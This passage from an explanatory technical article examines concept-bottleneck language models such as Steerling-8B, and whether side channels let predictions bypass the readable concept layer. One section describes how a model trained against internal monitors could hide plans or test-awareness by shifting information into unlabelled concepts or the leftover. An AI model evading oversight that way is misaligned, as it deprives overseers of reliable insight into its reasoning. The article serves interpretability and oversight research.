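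That exact fit also limits what the test can show. In the full model, the leftover restores whatever the concepts miss, so switching off any number of concepts would leave the final hidden state unchanged. A prediction can depend on 16 concepts alone only if the leftover is absent or held constant. If the 500-concept measurement treated the leftover the same way, it shows how many labelled concepts the labelled part uses, not how much of the real prediction comes from that part. The result would then be compatible with Morishige's one-sentence check, in which labelled concepts supplied only 7 to 18 percent. The 500 figure is also hard to reconcile with the limit of 32 labelled concepts per token, unless the test pooled several tokens or ran without the limit.

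### Training the layer that auditors read

Critics of the design object that Guide Labs trained the layer auditors are supposed to trust. An ordinary network isn't rewarded for what a probe later finds in it, so the probe's reading is at least independent evidence. When a loss rewards a readable layer for showing the right labels, the network can learn to show them there and compute its answer by a route that bypasses the layer.

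One reply is that the concept layer lies on the path to the output. Guide Labs argues that if predictions flow through concepts, editing the concepts will change what the model writes. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. In the earlier example, "football" had an activation of 0.9 and contributed 3.6 of the 8.0 points for the token "goal". Setting the activation to zero, with everything else held fixed, lowers the score to 4.4, as the auditor would predict.

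With the two activations swapped, however, the same edit lowers the score only to 7.6. The prediction is again exact, but most of the support for "goal" now comes from other parts of the sum. Madsen and colleagues also accept that, if a concept leaks, an auditor could predict exactly how editing it will change the output and still be misled by its label.

The layer's position is also a weakness, because it comes after the last of the 32 transformer layers. Attention passes information between tokens by reading their hidden states inside those earlier layers, so none of this information goes through the concept layer. The model could therefore carry a plan for a later sentence without showing it in the concept layer. The auditor would see only the plan's effect on each token as the model chose it.

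Even a plan that reached the concept layer might have no label there. Atlas's labels describe what passages of text are about, and only eight of the 33,732 concern AI alignment. A label such as "deception" would normally mark text that discusses deception rather than text written to deceive. Training makes this worse because the concept loss treats every concept not labelled in a passage as absent. If a model's hidden state encoded that it was being tested while it wrote about gardening, the loss would push any matching concept towards zero, because the passage contained nothing about tests.

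So far, the concept loss has rewarded only agreement with Atlas's labels, not the appearance of safety. Madsen and colleagues suggest basing rewards in later training on which concepts the model uses to reach a decision. That would put much more optimisation pressure on the layer, and models trained against internal monitors can learn to evade them. A model penalised for activating a concept could stop using it, or it could move the same information into the unlabelled concepts or the leftover. An auditor could tell these apart only with a second detector that played no part in the training, such as a probe on the earlier layers.

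## Four small language models compared: what a side channel does

Guide Labs' tests do not establish how much Steerling-8B depends on its leftover. Barbiero and colleagues compared side channels directly, at a much smaller scale. They trained four language models with concept layers, and one ordinary model, on text based on the TinyStories children's stories. All five used the same four-layer transformer and the same training settings. The four concept models differ mainly in how information can reach the output without passing through the concepts.

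Each of the four models has 623 concepts, which the researchers extracted with the same method as Guide Labs' Atlas, and a linear layer that turns concepts into scores for 2,000 possible tokens. The researchers trained that layer on the true concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, so the side channel is the main remaining way for information to bypass the concepts.

| Model | Side channel | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
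|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No concept layer | 4.2 | Baseline | None to measure |
| Concepts only | None | 4.9 | More than 10 times the baseline | Full |
| Free | Unrestricted | 9.8 | A small multiple of the baseline | About a third |
| Steerling-like | Trained not to repeat the concepts | 6.1 | A small multiple of the baseline | Lowest, but measured differently |
| Isolated | Cannot affect how the concept part learns | 6.0 | Lowest of the four | About two-thirds |

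A tenfold rise in perplexity means about 2.3 extra nats of loss per token. By comparison, the MLP codebooks in Tamkin and colleagues' Wikipedia model added 0.6 nats. The concepts-only model does so badly partly because its concepts describe what a passage is about, which is little help in predicting whether the next word is "the" or "ran". If the labels also applied to whole passages, as Atlas's do, a linear layer trained on them would learn to make the same prediction at every position in a passage. The result therefore applies to topic labels with a linear output layer, and a concept list that included grammar might do much better.

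Adding any of the three side channels closed most of the gap. The isolated model did best even though the free one has far more parameters. Barbiero and colleagues designed the isolated model themselves, and their error bars for steering reflect variation between 64 text samples, not between training runs.

### Accurate readings with less influence

The side channels did not make the concepts harder to read. All four models were good at scoring present concepts above absent ones, and the free and isolated models were slightly better than the other two. But when the researchers changed a concept, the next-token probabilities moved only about a third as far in the free model as in the concepts-only model.

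Suppose the concept "dog" is 1 in stories about dogs, and the concepts-only model gives it a weight of 2 for the token "bark". The concept then adds 2 to that token's score. Now add a side channel that carries a copy of the concept. The output layer can give the concept a weight of 2/3 and the copy a weight of 4/3. Together they add the same amount as before in every story, so the predictions and the language-modelling loss stay the same. The concept loss also stays the same, because the concept is still correct. But if an overseer sets "dog" to 0, the copy remains, and the score falls by 2/3 instead of 2.

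Neither loss favours one split between the concepts and the side channel over another. But the side channel will usually hold more detail than the concept, such as whether the dog is about to be mentioned again, and this pushes the model towards relying on it during training. An accuracy score for the concepts would not detect this change, because it measures whether the concepts can be decoded rather than how much the model uses them.

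A second test measured how much the concepts control the text. The researchers set a group of related concepts to 0 or to 1 and added up the probability of the tokens associated with the group. Changing the concepts from 0 to 1 more than doubled this total in the concepts-only and isolated models, and raised it less in the free model.

The Steerling-like model had the weakest effect of the four in the first test but the sharpest contrast in the second, where suppression drove the probability almost to zero. The researchers injected concept vectors into this model's early transformer layers, whereas they changed the other models' concept activations directly. The Steerling-like model's low score in the first test is therefore poor evidence that its leftover absorbs more of the concepts' influence than a free side channel does.

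### Isolation

Barbiero and colleagues explain their design with a model that recognises apples from two concepts, "round" and "size", and has a side channel that carries texture. If texture is the easier clue, the side channel quickly learns to recognise apples, and the concept part stops learning because little error remains.

The simplest version adds two scores:

$$f(z) = F(c(z);\theta) + r(z;\phi)$$

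Here $z$ is the input, $F$ is the score from the concepts, $r$ is the score from the side channel, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are their weights. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the push on $F$ for a picture of an apple is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of "apple". Suppose the concept part has learned nothing, so $F = 0$, while the side channel already gives $r = 4$ from texture. If both parts share one loss, $p$ is about 0.982 and the push on $F$ is about 0.018. Without the side channel, $p$ and the push would both be 0.5, making the push about 28 times as strong.

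*Isolation* requires the side channel to have no effect on what the concept part learns. Training the full model and then switching off the side channel should give the same result as never having had one:

$$\text{off}\left(\text{train}_t(f)\right) = \text{train}_t\left(\text{off}(f)\right) \quad \text{for any number of steps } t$$

To achieve this, Barbiero and colleagues use two losses:

$$L\left(F(c(z);\theta),\, y\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L\left(\mathrm{sg}\left[F(c(z);\theta)\right] + r(z;\phi),\, y\right)$$

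The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for *stop-gradient*. It leaves its contents unchanged when the network computes its output, but training treats them as a constant. The second loss therefore can't change $\theta$, and the first loss doesn't contain $r$. If training starts from the same weights and uses the same data, every update to $\theta$ is identical with and without the side channel, so the concept part ends up identical too. The side channel learns to correct the concept part's errors.

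The argument depends on the two parts sharing no other weights. In a language model, both usually take hidden states from the same transformer, so if the second loss adjusts that transformer, it also changes the concepts computed from it. Designers would also have to prevent the second loss from adjusting the transformer.

The results leave some doubt about whether isolation was exact. If it was, and the concept part was otherwise the same as the concepts-only model, switching off the side channel should reproduce the concepts-only model. The perplexity was similar, but even with the side channel off, changing a concept had only about two-thirds of the effect it had in the concepts-only model. The isolated model also read concepts slightly better. Random variation between training runs could explain both differences, as could a difference in how the concept parts were built or a side-channel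 loss that still reached the shared layers.

### Consistency

Isolation protects the concept part during training, but an overseer also wants to know what will happen when they edit a concept in the finished model. *Consistency* requires the full model to respond to an edit exactly as the concept part would by itself. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by 0.5:

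$$f(c', z) - f(c, z) = F(c') - F(c)$$

where $c'$ is the edited list of concepts. In the additive model this follows at once if the side channel reads only the input. The edit leaves $r(z)$ as it was, so it cancels in the subtraction. A side channel that also reads the concepts could counteract the edit, and the isolated model relies on its training objective to discourage that.

The same change in score can change the answer by different amounts. If the concept part gives a score of 0, lowering it by 0.5 takes the probability of "apple" from 50 to 38 percent. If texture adds 4, the same edit takes it from 98.2 to 97.1 percent. The overseer predicted the change in score correctly, but the model still classifies the object as an apple. In the small language models, at least, the average effect of an edit on the token probabilities was the same with the side channel on and off, so the side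 channel wasn't weakening the concepts' effect in this way.

### Is the trade-off an artefact?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from these results and their theory that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, and that their models match ordinary ones without compromising interpretability. This conclusion is broader than the experiment supports.

The paper requires an interpretable prediction to stay the same whenever the concepts stay the same. The isolated model meets that condition with its side channel off, but its perplexity is then about as bad as the concepts-only model's. With the side channel on, perplexity is low, but texture can change the answer while "round" and "size" stay fixed. So a single network can make an interpretable prediction and an accurate one, but they are different predictions. The paper also proves why they must differ.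 Concepts are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does. If they contain less, a prediction based only on them can't use the missing information.

Better design can remove unnecessary damage. The isolated model had lower perplexity than the Steerling-like one, and its concepts had about twice as much effect as those in the free model. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to letting the side channel reuse information about the concepts, which a Steerling-style loss discourages. For every token, an overseer can also compare the model's prediction with what it would have predicted from the concepts alone.

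Whether a trade-off remains after that depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) tested both cases with image classifiers. One task was to add two handwritten digits, using the digits themselves as concepts, which determine the sum. The other was to judge whether a face was male, young or attractive from concepts such as hair colour, which don't fully determine the answer.

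To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra replaced its contents with a value that didn't depend on the image and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They rounded all the concepts to 0 or 1, so leakage within their values could not distort the result. Classifiers trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for adding digits, which didn't require them. When the researchers added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel, classifiers with a flexible head reached high accuracy on the digits from the concepts alone, so the trade-off on that task was an artefact. On the faces, less reliance on the side channel generally meant lower accuracy.

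The measurements may somewhat exaggerate how much the unpenalised classifiers rely on the side channel. For most designs, Debot and Marra switched off the channel by inserting its average value, which these classifiers had never received in training, whereas the penalised ones had been trained with a fixed replacement.

They also trained one classifier with a separate loss for the concept part, much as isolation does, but this reduced reliance on the side channel only slightly. That makes sense, because isolation protects the concept part without limiting how much the full model depends on everything else. Their linear heads couldn't add digits accurately without the side channel. A linear head can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true", so the side channel has to supply that combination. All four language models also use a linear layer to turn concepts into token scores, so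 some of what their side channels carry may be combinations of listed concepts rather than missing information.

### Earlier classifiers with side channels

Researchers used isolation before it had that name. In 2022, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou built a classifier that added a side channel's score to a concept-based score, and they fitted the side channel only after finishing the concept-based part.

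*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed a completeness score, which estimates what share of the useful information about the label the concepts contain. Debot and Marra object that the score doesn't show whether a model uses the concepts or the side channel. If the concepts contain everything relevant and the side channel carries a copy, the score is perfect even when the head ignores the concepts.

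Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) stopped the side channel from carrying copies of the concepts in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. This prevents the problem in the "dog" example, but the side channel can still determine the answer from information that no concept covers, so Debot and Marra consider the approach insufficient for interpretability.

### An adversarially trained side channel

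The largest test of this approach uses Llama 3 8B. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) puts a concept layer between the transformer and the output, alongside an unlabelled layer that acts as a side channel. During training, a linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier assign equal probability to every concept. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

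The concepts were the categories of four data sets, which had between two categories (positive and negative reviews) and 14 (types of encyclopedia entry). To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen category. The perplexity in the table is Llama 3's perplexity on the generated text, so it measures fluency, not how well the steered model predicts real text.

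| Text | Chance (%) | Steered, no adversary (%) | Steered, with adversary (%) | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | Perplexity, no adversary | Perplexity, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50 | 57 | 82 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50 | 69 | 95 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News | 25 | 52 | 85 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 7 | 21 | 76 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

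Adversarial training greatly improved steering but changed accuracy at reading the concept from a text by less than half a percentage point on every data set. That accuracy was between 94 and 99 percent with or without the adversary. The small models showed the same pattern, though this network is more than a thousand times larger. Without the adversary, the model could detect the category almost perfectly, but changing the concept often had no visible effect on what it wrote. Steering without the adversary was close to random only on the film reviews, although Sun and colleagues describe it that way overall.

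Sun and colleagues also conclude that the concept layer doesn't compromise text quality, but the perplexity results are mixed. On Yelp reviews, perplexity is twice that of ordinary fine-tuning, and on film reviews the adversary nearly doubled it. They argue that differences of this size matter little because perplexity rises to around 500 when text stops being fluent.

The adversary is a single linear classifier, so the side channel may still hold concept information that a linear classifier can't detect. The models have at most 14 concepts, so the side channel must carry nearly everything else about the text. Sun and colleagues used a similar design to build a chatbot with concepts for harmful and harmless requests and replies. It identified harmful requests with 99.96 percent accuracy and followed an overseer's choice of reply type 91 percent of the time. An overseer could use it to detect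 harmful requests and control the type of reply, but would learn little about why it wrote a particular sentence.

Sun and colleagues' text classifiers have no side channel. They use between 208 and 476 concepts, which ChatGPT proposed separately for each category. The classifiers were between 94.1 and 99.3 percent accurate, about the same as ordinary fine-tuned ones. Part of that accuracy probably comes from how the researchers corrected the concept labels. If a review was negative, they set every concept from the "positive" list to zero, even if the review praised the food. The corrected labels therefore reveal the correct category, as the species-wide labels in the bird data did. Without the correction, accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower.

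The classifiers do depend on their concepts, though. When the researchers deleted "overpriced", 2,726 reviews switched from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79 percent of those reviews complained about prices.

### When an edit fails for another reason

A concept can be read correctly and still fail to influence the text, even when a side channel isn't the cause. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, extended the design to several attributes, so a user could request, for example, a positive review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense. For each attribute, a small classifier reads 32 numbers, which then adjust the language model's layers. Someone has to choose these numbers to generate a new review, and the obvious method is to adjust them until the classifiers' outputs match the requested attributes.

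The chosen numbers passed the classifiers, but the reviews often lacked the attributes the user had asked for. In four language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the text had the right attributes 41 to 47 percent of the time, and chance was 42.5 percent. The chosen numbers were three to seven times further from typical training values than numbers that worked. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, they disturbed the hidden states about 40 times as strongly as the numbers from a real review did. When Bing and Shao instead trained a small network to predict the average numbers for each combination of attributes, the same models produced the right attributes 55 to 76 percent of the time.

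A network may respond weakly to an edit because it gets its information elsewhere, or because it never learned what to do with the value it was given. In the four small models, the steering test fixed concepts at 0 or 1, the values the output layer had received as true labels during training, so the side channel is the more likely reason the free model responded so weakly.
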